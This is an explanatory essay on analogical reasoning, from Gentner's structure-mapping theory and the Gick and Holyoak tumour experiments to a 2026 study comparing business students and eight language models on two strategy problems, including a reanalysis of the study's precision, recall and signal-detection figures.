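# Do large language models reason by analogy as people do? Tests in strategic decision-making

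## Analogy in human reasoning and in business strategy

Analogical reasoning means using a familiar case to understand or solve an unfamiliar one. A student who pictures electric current as flowing water reasons by analogy, and so does a manager who copies a pricing model from another industry. Gentner (2025), one of the psychologists who shaped the field, writes in the encyclopedia entry *Analogy* that two things are analogous when the same relations hold among their parts, even if the parts have little in common. Early experiments used four-term puzzles, such as "horse is to donkey as wolf is to what?" In the 1980s, psychologists began using whole stories and problems.

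Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, solve many analogy problems too. Researchers disagree about whether the models find the shared relations or rely on answers in their training text. Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam (2026), in *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?*, studied this question in business by giving students and eight language models the same two stories and the same two problems. Their method and most of their vocabulary come from human psychology research that is more than forty years old.

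### A drone maker looks for a precedent

Sen and colleagues explain that vocabulary with an invented company, a mid-sized drone manufacturer. The company sells its drones outright and is considering charging clients by the flight hour instead, while keeping ownership of the machines and maintaining them. This new problem is the *target*, and any familiar case the managers borrow from is a *source*.

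The source most likely to come to mind is razors and blades, where the company sells the handle once and then earns on the blades for years. The drone case also has a durable product and repeat payments. The two cases have *surface similarity*, which means that they share objects, words or setting. A less obvious source is "power by the hour", a contract that Rolls-Royce pioneered for jet engines. The manufacturer keeps the engine, earns money in proportion to its use, and carries operating risks that used to fall on the customer. Jet engines and small drones may have little in common as objects, but the two arrangements have *structural similarity*, which means that they share a pattern of relations, above all causal ones.

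| | Razors and blades | Rolls-Royce engines | Drones by the flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the durable product | Customer | Manufacturer | Manufacturer |
| What the customer keeps paying for | Blades | Hours of use | Hours of flight |
| What replacement parts mean for the seller | Profit | Cost | Cost |

The razor comparison fails in the last row. A manager who followed it would look for profit in spare parts, but under an hourly contract the company would be buying those parts for itself. The mismatch is even greater in an earlier draft of the study, *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz, 2025), where the drone maker guarantees that its machines will be available.

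To find the right precedent, the managers first have to bring a possible source to mind, which is called *retrieval*. *Mapping* is lining up the parts and relations of one source with those of the target. Here, the engine corresponds to the drone, the airline to the client, and the engine's hours in the air to the drone's. *Matching* is choosing, among several candidate sources, the one whose structure fits the target best. It requires mapping each candidate and comparing the results, and people can fail at it by stopping at the first analogy that seems good enough. A *causal schema* is the abstract chain of causes that a source and a target share. For the engines and the drones, it might be "keep the machine, sell its use, bear the cost of its failures".

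### Structure-mapping and the three constraints

The best-known account of mapping is Gentner's structure-mapping theory (*Structure-Mapping*, 1983). It treats knowledge of a subject as a network of objects and statements about them. An attribute is a statement about one object, such as LARGE(x). A relation connects two or more, such as COLLIDE(x, y). A higher-order relation connects other relations. For example, CAUSE[COLLIDE(x, y), STRIKE(y, z)] means that x colliding with y caused y to strike z. People draw an analogy by pairing objects in the source with objects in the target, then carrying statements across. Gentner proposed that they drop attributes and keep relations where possible. When they have to choose among relations, they prefer those connected by higher-order relations to isolated ones, a preference Gentner called the systematicity principle.

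Her main example is the old comparison of the atom to the solar system. The sun goes with the nucleus and the planets go with the electrons. Nobody concludes that the nucleus is yellow, because yellowness is an attribute. "The planet revolves around the sun" does carry over. But consider two relations of identical form: the sun is more massive than the planet, and the sun is hotter than the planet. Only the first makes it into the atom. The reason lies in the equations of motion,

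$$F = \frac{G\,m_p m_s}{R^2} = m_p a_p = m_s a_s$$

where the masses of planet and sun ($m_p$ and $m_s$), their accelerations ($a_p$ and $a_s$), their distance $R$ and the force $F$ between them all constrain one another, with $G$ the gravitational constant. Weaken the attraction and the distance grows. Make the planet the heavier body and the sun would circle it. Temperature appears nowhere in this system, so it stays behind. A person need not know the equations for this to work; a vague sense that mass, force and motion hang together is enough.

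Systematicity also explains why Rolls-Royce is a better analogy than razors in the drone example. "The customer pays again and again" is a relation that holds for both razors and drones, so a rule that only preserved relations would accept the razor analogy. But the razor case lacks the system around that relation, in which the seller owns the machine, earns only while it runs, and therefore loses money whenever it breaks. The Rolls-Royce case has the whole system and supports what Gentner calls a candidate inference, a conclusion that holds in the source and that nobody has yet drawn about the target. The drone maker might infer that it should now spend more on making its machines reliable. Such inferences are guesses, and Gentner's 2025 entry lists the checks they must pass: they must be structurally consistent, must not contradict known facts about the target, and, where there is a goal,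 should bear on it.

The 1983 rules leave out the goal, since they depend only on the form of the knowledge and not on its content or what anyone wants from it. Keith Holyoak, another psychologist, made the goal central, defining analogy as "similarity with respect to a goal". He and the philosopher Paul Thagard later described good analogies as the joint product of three constraints: similarity of the elements, structure, and purpose.

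Sen and colleagues restate similarity, structure and purpose in terms of graphs whose nodes are concepts and whose links are causal. Let $G_T$ be the true causal structure of the target, $g_T$ the manager's own, possibly faulty, picture of it, and $g_i$ the manager's picture of source $i$. Similarity is the overlap in nodes between $g_i$ and $g_T$, and structure is the overlap in the pattern of their links. Purpose is whether $g_i$ is closer to $G_T$ than $g_T$ is, so that borrowing the source improves on what the manager already believed. Nobody can see $G_T$ in advance, so managers can only compare a source with their own picture of the target. If that picture is wrong, a bad source can look like an excellent fit.

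### The fortress and the tumour

Experiments on whether people can solve problems by analogy go back to *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980). The target problem was a puzzle that the psychologist Karl Duncker had published decades earlier. A patient has a stomach tumour that no surgeon can remove. High-intensity rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue they pass through, while low-intensity rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that their combined intensity destroys it.

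The source was a war story in which a general wants to take a fortress at the centre of a country. Many roads lead to the fortress, all mined so that small groups can pass but a large force would set off the mines. He divides his army, sends each group down a different road, and has them arrive together. The fortress corresponds to the tumour, the army corresponds to the rays, and the causal schema is "split a force and let it converge". The fit is good but not perfect. For example, the mines would destroy the army itself, whereas strong rays would destroy healthy tissue.

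In one experiment, Gick and Holyoak told people to use the story and let them reread it as they worked. Of the 47 people who had the fortress story, 76% proposed converging rays in full or in part, compared with 8% of the 50 who had no story. Another 45 people read a version with a similar setting and the same solution, but with a problem much less like the doctor's, and 49% of them did so. Success therefore depended partly on how closely the problem in the story resembled the doctor's.

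A later experiment in the same paper removed this help. Participants first memorised three stories, supposedly for a test of recall, with the fortress story in the middle, and then got the tumour problem. In the *hint condition*, the instructions mentioned that one of the stories might be useful, without naming it, and 11 of 12 people found the solution. Without the hint, 3 of 15 did. Two of those three gave only partial solutions and reported that they had not thought of using the stories, so perhaps one person in fifteen noticed the analogy unprompted. The experiment was a demanding test of retrieval and mapping, but it barely tested matching, because Gick and Holyoak had written the other two stories to be as unlike the tumour problem as possible.

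Gick and Holyoak returned to the problem in 1983, and later studies use their figures as a benchmark. Sen and colleagues report that 8 of 28 people (29%) solved the problem without a hint and 14 of 28 (50%) solved it with one. The second figure probably needs correcting. Pedone et al. (2001), a team that included Holyoak, say the same people tried the problem twice, once before the hint and once after. They report that about 10% of people solved it with no story, while about 30% of those given a story solved it before the hint and roughly another 50% after it, for a total near 80%. If so, the 14 are additional solvers, which means 22 of the 28 eventually solved the problem and the hint helped considerably more than a rise from 29% to 50% would suggest.

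Novick and Holyoak (1991) explain that if people do better with a hint than without one, retrieval is a necessary step that they have trouble taking by themselves. The people in these experiments had read the story minutes before and could map it to the problem as soon as someone pointed to it, but it did not occur to them on their own. Having a second attempt could account for a little of the 1983 gain, but the 1980 experiment compared separate groups with one attempt each, and its gap was larger.

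The usual explanation for why people don't think of the story is that the features of a problem act as cues to memory, and a problem about a doctor and a tumour contains few cues to an army. How people took in the source also matters. Pedone and colleagues replaced the story with plain diagrams of arrows converging on a point. Before the hint, students who had seen still diagrams solved the tumour problem no more often than students who had seen none. When the arrows moved, 55% solved it unprompted. Reading two different convergence stories also helps. In the 1983 experiments, people read two stories and described what they had in common. According to Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), the better their description captured the shared solution, the more likely they were to solve the problem. They seem to have stored the schema itself and not just a particular story.

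Some researchers have objected that memorising stories in a laboratory is nothing like ordinary life, and in one study people produced many more analogies when they had to win an argument than when they had a memory task. But they may have made up those analogies on the spot rather than remembered them. Máximo Trench and Ricardo Minervino avoided this problem in 2015 by using popular films that their participants had already seen, including *Jurassic Park*. Gentner reports that 70% drew on the film when the new situation resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when the similarity was only structural. Even 30% is well above one in fifteen. Gentner also gives two reasons to be less pessimistic about human memory. Things that look alike often work alike, so a surface cue is often a decent guide. Experts also retrieve by structure more often than novices do, possibly because they have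 learned names for the structures.

### Why strategists use analogies, and how they go wrong

Managers deciding on a new market or a new business model often lack the data that careful deduction requires. Sen and colleagues, drawing on a 2005 paper by the strategy scholars Giovanni Gavetti, Daniel Levinthal and Jan Rivkin, argue that analogy is useful in such cases. It gives managers a provisional explanation of how the new situation works, and so a course of action to try, before they have the evidence to justify it. Market entry, acquisitions and corporate turnarounds all call for this kind of guess. Some of these guesses are straightforward. JustPark, for example, applied Airbnb's model for spare rooms to unused parking spaces.

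According to the same literature, analogies can also mislead, because they tend to draw attention to surface resemblance and they narrow the range of options that people consider. The tumour experiments showed a small narrowing effect. People given no story offered an average of 2.12 solutions other than converging rays, while people given the fortress story offered 1.17. This is harmless when the story is the right one. But in another of the 1980 experiments, 24 participants suggested that the general should send his groups down a single road one after another. Ten of them went on to propose spreading the rays out over time, compared with 3 of the other 21 participants. This proposal does not work, because the tumour and the healthy tissue still receive the same dose.

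Kodak is the standard business case. Its executives had modelled cameras and film on Gillette's razors and blades, with great success. Then, as Sen and colleagues tell it, they treated digital images as if they were film. The objects matched, since both were pictures. But digital pictures use up no film, so taking photographs no longer led customers to buy supplies, and the whole business had depended on that link. The source had been a good one for decades, but the target had changed. Their other example is Blockbuster, the video rental chain, whose managers regarded Netflix as a version of their own DVD distribution and therefore as redundant. Both companies rented out films, but Netflix did it by subscription and without shops.

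These stories are easy to tell afterwards, and Sen and colleagues cite no study for the Blockbuster one. They warn that famous successes of analogy may reflect survivorship bias. The warning applies equally to famous failures, since nobody has counted the firms that reasoned from a poor analogy and did well anyway. It is also hard for a historian to establish which better analogies were available to Kodak's executives at the time. Laboratory problems with a known right answer are artificial, but they let researchers count right and wrong answers and give the same problem to a machine.

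### What a language model is

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Its developers train it on enormous quantities of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers so that the word that actually came next gets a higher probability, and then train it further to follow instructions. To produce an answer, the program picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats. This procedure doesn't specifically target analogy, so any skill at it must be a by-product. A reasoning model is trained further, often with rewards for correct final answers, to write out intermediate steps before it answers. This takes more computation but lets the model propose a source, test it against the problem and drop it. Of the eight models that Sen and colleagues tested, three were reasoning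 models (o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Grok 3 mini), while GPT-4 was not. Retrieval in such an experiment is also a different task for a model than for a student, who has to remember a story from a few minutes ago, because the model's input still contains both stories word for word.

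## How people and language models were compared on two business problems

In the classic experiments with the tumour puzzle, choosing the right story was easy because the others had almost nothing to do with the problem. Sen and colleagues made the choice harder by writing two source stories and two target problems, and pairing each story with a different problem. Each story contains the causal schema that solves its paired problem but doesn't help with the other, so for either problem, one story is useful and the other is a distraction. Solvers aren't told which story is the useful one.

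### The radiation story and the factory

In the first story, Dr. Clarke, a cancer specialist, has a patient with severe side effects because the radiation used on her tumour also damages the organs around it. Clarke starts aiming several beams at the tumour from different angles.

This is Duncker's tumour puzzle with its solution included. The medical case was the target in the 1980 experiments, but here it is the source, and the target is a problem about a factory in a coastal city named Industria. Transport by sea has become too expensive, so the factory needs a supply centre closer to the city. The coast has little room for expansion, an airport is not an option, and neither the roads nor the railway can carry everything the factory needs. The managers want a steady supply without overwhelming the roads or the railway or spoiling the coastline.

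The schema that links the two is "split and converge":

| | Radiation story | Factory problem |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Destroy the tumour | Keep the factory supplied |
| What has to arrive | A high dose of radiation | A large volume of goods |
| Why a single path fails | The full dose harms tissue on the way | The full volume overwhelms the road or the railway |
| Solution | Several weaker beams meet at the tumour | Several smaller flows of goods meet at the factory |

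The factory problem should be easier than the tumour problem in one respect, because it names both roads and railways. The tumour problem never mentions more than one way of reaching the tumour, while the fortress story mentions many roads, and Gick and Holyoak expected this difference to make the solution harder to find. But the factory problem is also vaguer. Duncker's doctor has one tool and one clear dilemma, whereas a factory manager could sensibly propose night deliveries, bigger warehouses or local suppliers. These ideas don't count as solutions in this experiment because they don't use the schema.

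### The dolphin story and the training programme

In the second story, shipwrecked sailors of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries told of dolphins that had gently nudged them towards an island with fruit and water. Marine biologists later found that dolphins do like to push swimmers around, but in every direction. The sailors whom dolphins pushed out to sea never came home to report it. Trusting the survivors' accounts alone is an example of *survivorship bias*, which means judging from the cases that made it through some filter and forgetting those that did not. The story's last sentence states this general lesson, so readers don't have to work it out themselves.

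In the matching problem, a human resources (HR) department runs a trial of a training programme in agile methods, a way of organising work in short cycles, for high-potential employees. Participation is voluntary, and staff from the marketing department may quit at any time. Those who complete the programme raise their productivity by 23% on average. The company then makes the training compulsory for everybody, and average productivity falls by 8%. The task is to explain how this could have happened.

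The intended answer is that the 23% describes only the people who volunteered and stayed. Those who quit are like the sailors who drowned, since neither group appears in the evidence. A made-up example shows how both figures can be true of the same training. Suppose a fifth of the staff would gain 23% from it and everyone else would lose 16%. If those who would lose drop out of the trial, the average gain is 23%, but if they have to stay, the average is a loss of about 8%.

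The dolphin story is an imperfect match for the HR problem too, because the sailors survived by luck, while the employees chose whether to stay. Solvers of the HR problem have to explain something that has already gone wrong, using clues in the text (participation was voluntary, people could quit, the average covers those who finished), whereas solvers of the factory problem have to come up with a plan. A student who had learned about survivorship bias in a statistics course could answer the HR question without using the dolphin story.

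### The students

Sen and colleagues recruited 210 students from the core strategy course of a business school in France. They describe the students as undergraduates in one passage and master's students in another. They excluded 11, including two who had pasted in answers from a language model, leaving 199.

Each student read both stories in random order, with three minutes for each. As in the 1983 experiments, the students summarised each story and rated how plausible and how easy to understand it was. They rated the dolphin story easier to understand than the radiation story (4.47 against 3.91 on a five-point scale) but less plausible (3.52 against 4.08). Each student then received one of the two problems at random and had six minutes to write down as many solutions as possible. In the hint condition, the instructions added that "you can use one of the stories" from the summarising exercise.

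It is less clear when the students saw the hint. In the 2025 draft, Puranam and colleagues say they gave it after the six minutes had passed and then allowed three more minutes for rewriting, so the same people would have worked both without it and with it. In their tables, however, 48 students had the factory problem and 59 had the HR problem without a hint, and 46 had each problem with a hint. These numbers add up to 199, so each student seems to have been in only one condition. The 2026 article leaves out the three extra minutes and places the hint in the task instructions, which fits the counts better.

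The effect of the hint is therefore a difference between separate groups of people. The 1983 figures are a poor comparison for it because, according to Pedone et al., they come from two attempts by the same people.

### The eight models

The draft covers only GPT-4, as it stood in September 2024, with 15 runs in each of four conditions (two problems, each with and without a hint). For the article, Sen and colleagues tested eight models:

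- GPT-4 and o3-mini, from OpenAI
- Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Gemma 3 27B, from Google
- DeepSeek V3
- Llama 3.3 70B, from Meta
- Mistral 7B Instruct
- Grok 3 mini, from xAI

The models vary widely in size, with 7 billion adjustable numbers in Mistral 7B and 671 billion in DeepSeek V3. Each model went through 16 trials per condition, giving 8 × 4 × 16 = 512 responses in total. The models followed the same sequence as the students but had no time limits.

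Sen and colleagues set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses each next word, to 0.7 to imitate the models' normal settings. At zero, a model always chooses the most likely word, so repeated trials come out almost identical.

Each of a model's sixteen trials started afresh, with no trace of the earlier ones, but unlike the answers of sixteen students, they all came from the same model reading the same text. Sen and colleagues warn that the responses are not independent and that readers should treat the error bars on the models' results with caution. They justify the small number of trials by the fact that a model's answers to the same prompt vary little. That is reasonable, but while sixteen trials show fairly well how a model handles one wording of a problem, they give very little idea of how it would handle another.

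The experimenters preregistered two parts of the work, meaning they publicly filed their plan before collecting the data. These were the test of whether a hint helps students, as it had in the classic studies, and the extension to seven more models. They did not preregister the first runs of GPT-4, or the comparison of how people and models choose between stories, which they describe as exploratory.

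### From scoring by hand to scoring by GPT-5

For the draft, Puranam and colleagues drew the causal schema of each pair as a diagram of boxes and arrows, then read every response and judged whether it followed the diagram. The article had 512 responses to grade, and they considered this method too slow and too subjective, so they used GPT-5, a newer model that was not among the eight tested, to do the grading.

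GPT-5 compared each response with the schema using *embeddings*. An embedding turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists even if their wording differs. The distance between two lists indicates how much the meanings differ. The score for a response depended on how many of the schema's key ideas it contained and whether they came in the right causal order. In the HR problem, for example, "false generalization" counted for more if it came after "biased outcomes", as it does in the schema. A response above a certain threshold counted as a solution. Sen and colleagues report results for a medium threshold and found broadly similar results with a stricter and a more lenient one.

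As a check, Sen and colleagues had GPT-5 score the responses that they had already scored by hand. It agreed with the hand scores on 82% of the students' responses and on up to 93% of the models'. They call this "very high convergence", but that overstates the result for the students. Hand scoring had found solutions from 36 of the 199 students, so a grader that rejected every answer would also have agreed on 82%. It would be more useful to know how many of the 36 solutions GPT-5 found. The figure for the models is better evidence. In the draft, GPT-4 had solved the problem in 45 of its 60 runs, so a grader that accepted every answer would have agreed only 75% of the time.

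The students' solution rates are also exactly the same in the article as in the draft. If GPT-5 disagreed with the human graders about 18% of the students, or roughly 36 people, using its grades would probably have changed at least one of the four rates, unless the disagreements cancelled out within every group. A simpler explanation is that the article still uses the human graders' scores for the students and GPT-5's for the models. In that case people and models had different graders, and a grader that looks for key ideas may well favour long, fluent answers over the notes of a student who had six minutes to write.

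This doesn't overturn the main comparison, because the draft used human graders for both GPT-4 and the students and found a wide gap between them. The comparison between people and the other seven models depends on GPT-5's grading.

### Who solved the problems

The table gives the students' results and the hand-scored results for GPT-4 from the draft.

| | Students, no hint | Students, hint | GPT-4, no hint | GPT-4, hint |
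|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 3 of 48 (6.3%) | 4 of 46 (8.7%) | 1 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| HR | 12 of 59 (20.3%) | 17 of 46 (37.0%) | 14 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

For students with the factory problem, the hint made almost no difference. The gain was 2.4 percentage points, or about one extra person in a group of 46. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 points worse to 13 points better, so the data are consistent with a modest benefit, no benefit or some harm.

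On the HR problem the gain was nearly 17 points, but the same calculation gives a range from just below zero to about 34 points. Sen and colleagues say that the hint increased the use of analogy on both problems, as they expected. The solutions alone provide suggestive evidence of this on the HR problem and almost none on the factory problem.

The students also did much worse than people in the older studies, and Sen and colleagues think this was partly because they had to choose between two stories. That may have contributed, but most of the difficulty with the factory problem must have had another cause, and the problem's vagueness is an obvious possibility. In the 1980 experiment with three stories, an equally vague hint was enough for 11 of 12 people. If the French students had picked a story by tossing a coin and were otherwise as capable as those twelve, nearly half would have solved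 the factory problem, but fewer than one in ten did. No group of students read the radiation story alone, so we can't tell how much the second story lowered their success rate.

Many of the models did far better. With a hint, the three reasoning models solved the problems in roughly 60% to 100% of trials, and Grok 3 mini reached 100%. (Sen and colleagues give the range as 60% to 80% in their introduction.) Even with a hint, most of the other models solved the factory problem in only 10% to 50% of trials, compared with 20% to 80% for the HR problem. Survivorship bias was the easier schema for the models to apply, as it was for the students.

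The extra training of reasoning models may well have contributed to this, but the eight models also differ in size, age, developer and training text. Two models without that training also did better than such an explanation would predict. DeepSeek V3 was an exception to the poor results on the factory problem, and Sen and colleagues write that GPT-4 performed much like the reasoning models. GPT-4's result on the factory problem is unclear. DeepSeek V3 is the only exception they name there, which would mean that GPT-4 scored 50% or lower on a problem it had solved in all 15 hinted runs of the draft. Either the new runs or the new scoring changed its result, or they worded the summary loosely.

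### Why a correct solution does not show an analogy

Sen and colleagues state that a solver can arrive at the right schema without taking it from a story. This matters for the HR problem, where GPT-4 gave the survivorship explanation in 14 of 15 runs without any hint. In the draft, Puranam and colleagues say that the model "used an analogy" in these runs, although GPT-4 never said it had used a story when asked afterwards.

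GPT-4 may have given 14 correct answers because it recognised a familiar exercise. Survivorship bias is a standard topic in statistics and business teaching, and the HR problem resembles a textbook exercise on it, so a model trained on many such texts could supply the usual explanation. The dolphin story in the model's input could also have steered the answer, even though the model did not mention it afterwards. Giving GPT-4 the HR problem with no stories would test this. If it still succeeded 14 times out of 15, the dolphin story would be irrelevant. The classic studies included a group with no story, but this study had no such group of students or models. It is therefore also unclear whether the story helped the 12 students who solved the HR problem without a hint.

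The factory results for GPT-4 are better evidence of borrowing. Both stories were in the input with or without the hint, which was a single added instruction. Adding it raised solutions from 1 in 15 to 15 in 15. The hint contains no information about factories, so it should have made little difference if GPT-4 had been relying on general knowledge of logistics. Most likely, the hint led the model to apply the radiation story to the factory.

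Even so, this shows only that GPT-4 could use the right story, not that it could tell which story was right. There were just two stories, and solvers could offer several solutions. A solver that applied both stories to every problem would always include the correct schema and score 100%, because irrelevant suggestions carried no penalty. A student who picked one story and got it wrong would score nothing. Trying both stories therefore raises the solution rate with a hint, and this is much easier for a language model than for a student with six minutes. To find out whether solvers had chosen between the stories, the experimenters also had to look at which story each solver claimed to have used.

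### Newer models

Sen and colleagues submitted the article in May 2025, and it appeared online in February 2026. They call their findings "time bound" and recommend that others repeat the comparison as models improve. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the two-story experiment on models released in 2026. All three reasoning models in the study were small, inexpensive versions, so stronger models were available even in 2025.

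The nearest recent work, *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026), compares people with six models, including GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, on 846 four-term word puzzles of the "horse is to donkey" kind, and has people judge the quality of the answers. Those puzzles don't require retrieving stories or choosing between rival sources, so good performance would not show that a newer model can pick the right precedent for a business problem.

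A rerun would also need changes to be informative. GPT-4 and Grok 3 mini each scored 100% with a hint on at least one of the problems, so a stronger model could not score higher there. The factory problem without a hint, which GPT-4 solved in one of 15 runs, would be a harder test, especially alongside trials in which the model sees no stories.

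## Choosing the right story: precision, recall and the readiness to say yes

To see how well solvers chose between the two stories, Sen and colleagues asked the models after each task whether they had used either story and which one they considered more useful. The students also reported which story they had used. All the precision and recall results depend on these self-reports, which can be wrong about how a solver reached an answer.

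### Four possible outcomes

Take one story, such as the radiation story. It is either the right source for a solver's problem or the wrong one, and the solver either claims to have used it or doesn't. This gives four outcomes:

- true positive (TP): the story is right and the solver claims it
- false negative (FN): the story is right and the solver doesn't claim it
- false positive (FP): the story is wrong and the solver claims it
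- true negative (TN): the story is wrong and the solver doesn't claim it

A table of these counts is called a *confusion matrix*. Puranam and colleagues give the following counts for the hint condition in their 2025 draft:

| | TP | FN | FP | TN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, radiation story | 12 | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| Students, dolphin story | 18 | 28 | 6 | 40 |
| GPT-4, radiation story | 15 | 0 | 14 | 1 |
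| GPT-4, dolphin story | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |

In the first row, 12 of the 46 students with the factory problem correctly claimed the radiation story, and 6 of the 46 students with the HR problem claimed it incorrectly.

Three measures summarise each row:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+FN+FP+TN}$$

*Precision* is the share of a solver's claims that were right. *Recall* is how often the solver claimed the story when it was right. *Accuracy* is the share of all decisions, to claim or not to claim, that were right. For the students and the radiation story, precision is 12/18 = 0.67, recall is 12/46 = 0.26 and accuracy is 52/92 = 0.57.

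| | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, radiation story | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Students, dolphin story | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4, radiation story | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4, dolphin story | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| A solver that always says yes | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Puranam and colleagues conclude that people have high precision and low recall, while GPT-4 has the reverse. They overstate people's precision in one passage, where they write that a source the students selected "was always correct". The students' precision was 0.75, so about one in four of their selections was wrong.

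Students who claimed the right story also often failed to solve the problem. Of the students given the factory problem, twelve claimed the radiation story after the hint, but only four solved the problem. At least eight of the twelve therefore had the right source but didn't carry its schema over to the factory. Perhaps they matched the story to the problem but couldn't map its solution, or perhaps they named a story they had barely used.

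### A solver that always says yes

The last row of the table describes an imaginary solver that claims both stories for every problem. It never misses a right story, so its recall is 1.0. Each story is right for half of the problems, so half of its claims are right and its precision is 0.5.

GPT-4 behaved almost exactly like the imaginary solver, claiming both stories in 29 of its 30 runs with a hint. In the remaining run, on the HR problem, it claimed only the dolphin story, which accounts for the whole difference between their results.

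In this experiment, a solver who ignored the problem and chose stories at random would have an average precision of 0.5, however many they chose. Choosing one story in ten, for example, would give a precision of about 0.5 and a recall of 0.1. The students' precision scores of 0.67 and 0.75 are therefore a third and a half of the way from chance to a perfect score of 1.

The draft also reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number:

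$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

GPT-4 scored 0.68 and 0.67 on the two stories, well above the students' 0.38 and 0.51. But always answering yes would score 0.67, so GPT-4's higher scores aren't evidence that it chose well.

Precision depends on the make-up of the test as well as on the solver. Let $\pi$ be the proportion of candidate stories that fit, $H$ the rate at which a solver claims stories that fit, and $F$ the rate at which it claims stories that don't. Then

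$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi H}{\pi H + (1-\pi)F}$$

With a hint, the students claimed the right story 26% or 39% of the time and the wrong one 13% of the time, which gives a precision of 0.67 or 0.75. Their precision is high partly because the experiment offered them two stories, one of which was right. If those rates stayed the same but only one candidate in ten fitted, precision would fall to 0.18 or 0.25, compared with 0.10 for always saying yes. Sen and colleagues note that a real strategic decision may involve dozens of plausible comparisons.

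### Telling the stories apart

A solver may have low precision either because it cannot tell which story fits or because it can tell but still accepts the one that does not. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgments, separates these possibilities.

The theory assumes that each story gives the solver some impression of how well it fits. Right stories make a stronger impression on average, but the two kinds overlap, and the solver says yes whenever the impression passes a certain threshold. *Sensitivity*, written $d'$ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong stories make, measured in standard deviations. *Response bias*, written $c$, describes where the threshold lies, and so how ready the solver is to say yes in general. The formulas are

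$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

where $H$ is the hit rate (the same as recall), $F$ is the false-alarm rate, FP/(FP + TN), and $z$ converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion of the curve below it. A $d'$ of zero means that the solver says yes to right and wrong stories equally often. A positive $c$ means that it is reluctant to say yes, and a negative $c$ means that it says yes readily.

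GPT-4's rates of 100% cause a difficulty, because $z(1)$ is infinite. A standard correction adds 0.5 to the number of yes answers and 1 to the number of cases. For the students and the radiation story, this gives

$$H = \frac{12.5}{47} = 0.266, \quad F = \frac{6.5}{47} = 0.138, \quad d' = -0.63 - (-1.09) = 0.46$$

Neither the draft nor the article reports sensitivity or bias. The values in the following table are calculated from the draft's counts for the hint condition, using these formulas with the correction.

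| | Sensitivity ($d'$) | Response bias ($c$) |
|---|---|---|
| Students, radiation story | 0.46 | +0.86 |
| Students, dolphin story | 0.82 | +0.68 |
| GPT-4, radiation story | 0.54 | −1.59 |
| GPT-4, dolphin story | 0 | −1.86 |

The students and GPT-4 have large biases in opposite directions. Their sensitivities differ less, and on the radiation story GPT-4's is slightly higher.

The samples are too small to rank them. GPT-4's $d'$ of 0.54 depends on the one run in which it left out the radiation story. Its $d'$ would have been zero if it had claimed the story in that run too, and 0.85 if it had left the story out in one more. For the students, the approximate 95% confidence interval is −0.1 to 1.1 on the radiation story and 0.2 to 1.4 on the dolphin story, so only the dolphin result clearly shows that they could tell when a story fitted.

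When a solver almost always says yes, its answers contain little information about what it can distinguish, so GPT-4's zero on the dolphin story doesn't prove that it couldn't tell the stories apart, either. A solver that claimed right stories 99.9% of the time and wrong ones 93% of the time would have a $d'$ of 1.6, about twice the students' best value, yet it would claim all 30 stories in a test of this size about one time in three.

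Puranam and colleagues take the students' positive bias to mean that people claim an analogy only when they are highly confident, but they didn't measure confidence. A student who forgot the stories, or ran out of time before thinking about them, counts as saying no, just like a student who considered a story and rejected it. The classic tumour experiments suggest that many people don't think of the earlier story. A hint should make this less common, but these students had only six minutes to solve a vague problem. The calculation also assumes that all the students shared one threshold, although some may claim stories readily and others never.

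### What happened without a hint

Without a hint, GPT-4 didn't claim either story in any of its 30 runs. Each story was the right one in 15 of those runs, so GPT-4's recall was zero for both. Its precision, the share of its claims that were right, was undefined (0/0) because it made no claims.

The draft gives this precision as 0.00. A note below the table explains that 0/0 is undefined and "usually noted as zero", but its asterisk is in the recall column, where the value is 0/15, which is zero. A true precision of zero would mean that GPT-4 had claimed stories and been wrong every time, but it claimed none, even in the 14 runs in which it solved the HR problem.

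The 107 students who had no hint made only 20 claims:

| | TP | FN | FP | TN | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation story | 3 | 45 | 4 | 55 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Dolphin story | 13 | 46 | 0 | 48 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

All 13 students who claimed the dolphin story had the HR problem, which would be very unlikely if they had claimed it at random. The students showed no such skill with the radiation story. Of the 107 students, 48 had the factory problem, so random claims would have been right about 45% of the time, slightly more often than the students' 43%. Sen and colleagues present the students' precision of "40% or higher" as an advantage over the models, but guessing would produce precision at the lower end of that range.

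The hint made students readier to say yes, as it did GPT-4. The 107 students without a hint made 20 claims, and the 92 students with one made 42. The number of correct claims rose, but among students with the factory problem, wrong claims of the dolphin story also rose, from none of 48 to 6 of 46. Precision on that story fell from 1.00 to 0.75. Response bias, calculated the same way as before, fell from +1.54 to +0.68 for the dolphin story and from +1.45 to +0.86 for the radiation story. These shifts were much smaller than GPT-4's.

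### Results for the eight models

In the 2026 article, Sen and colleagues report a similar jump in recall for most of the eight models. Without a hint, recall was near zero for all except Gemma 3 27B, which accepted the right story every time. With a hint, every model reached 100% except Mistral 7B, which stayed at zero.

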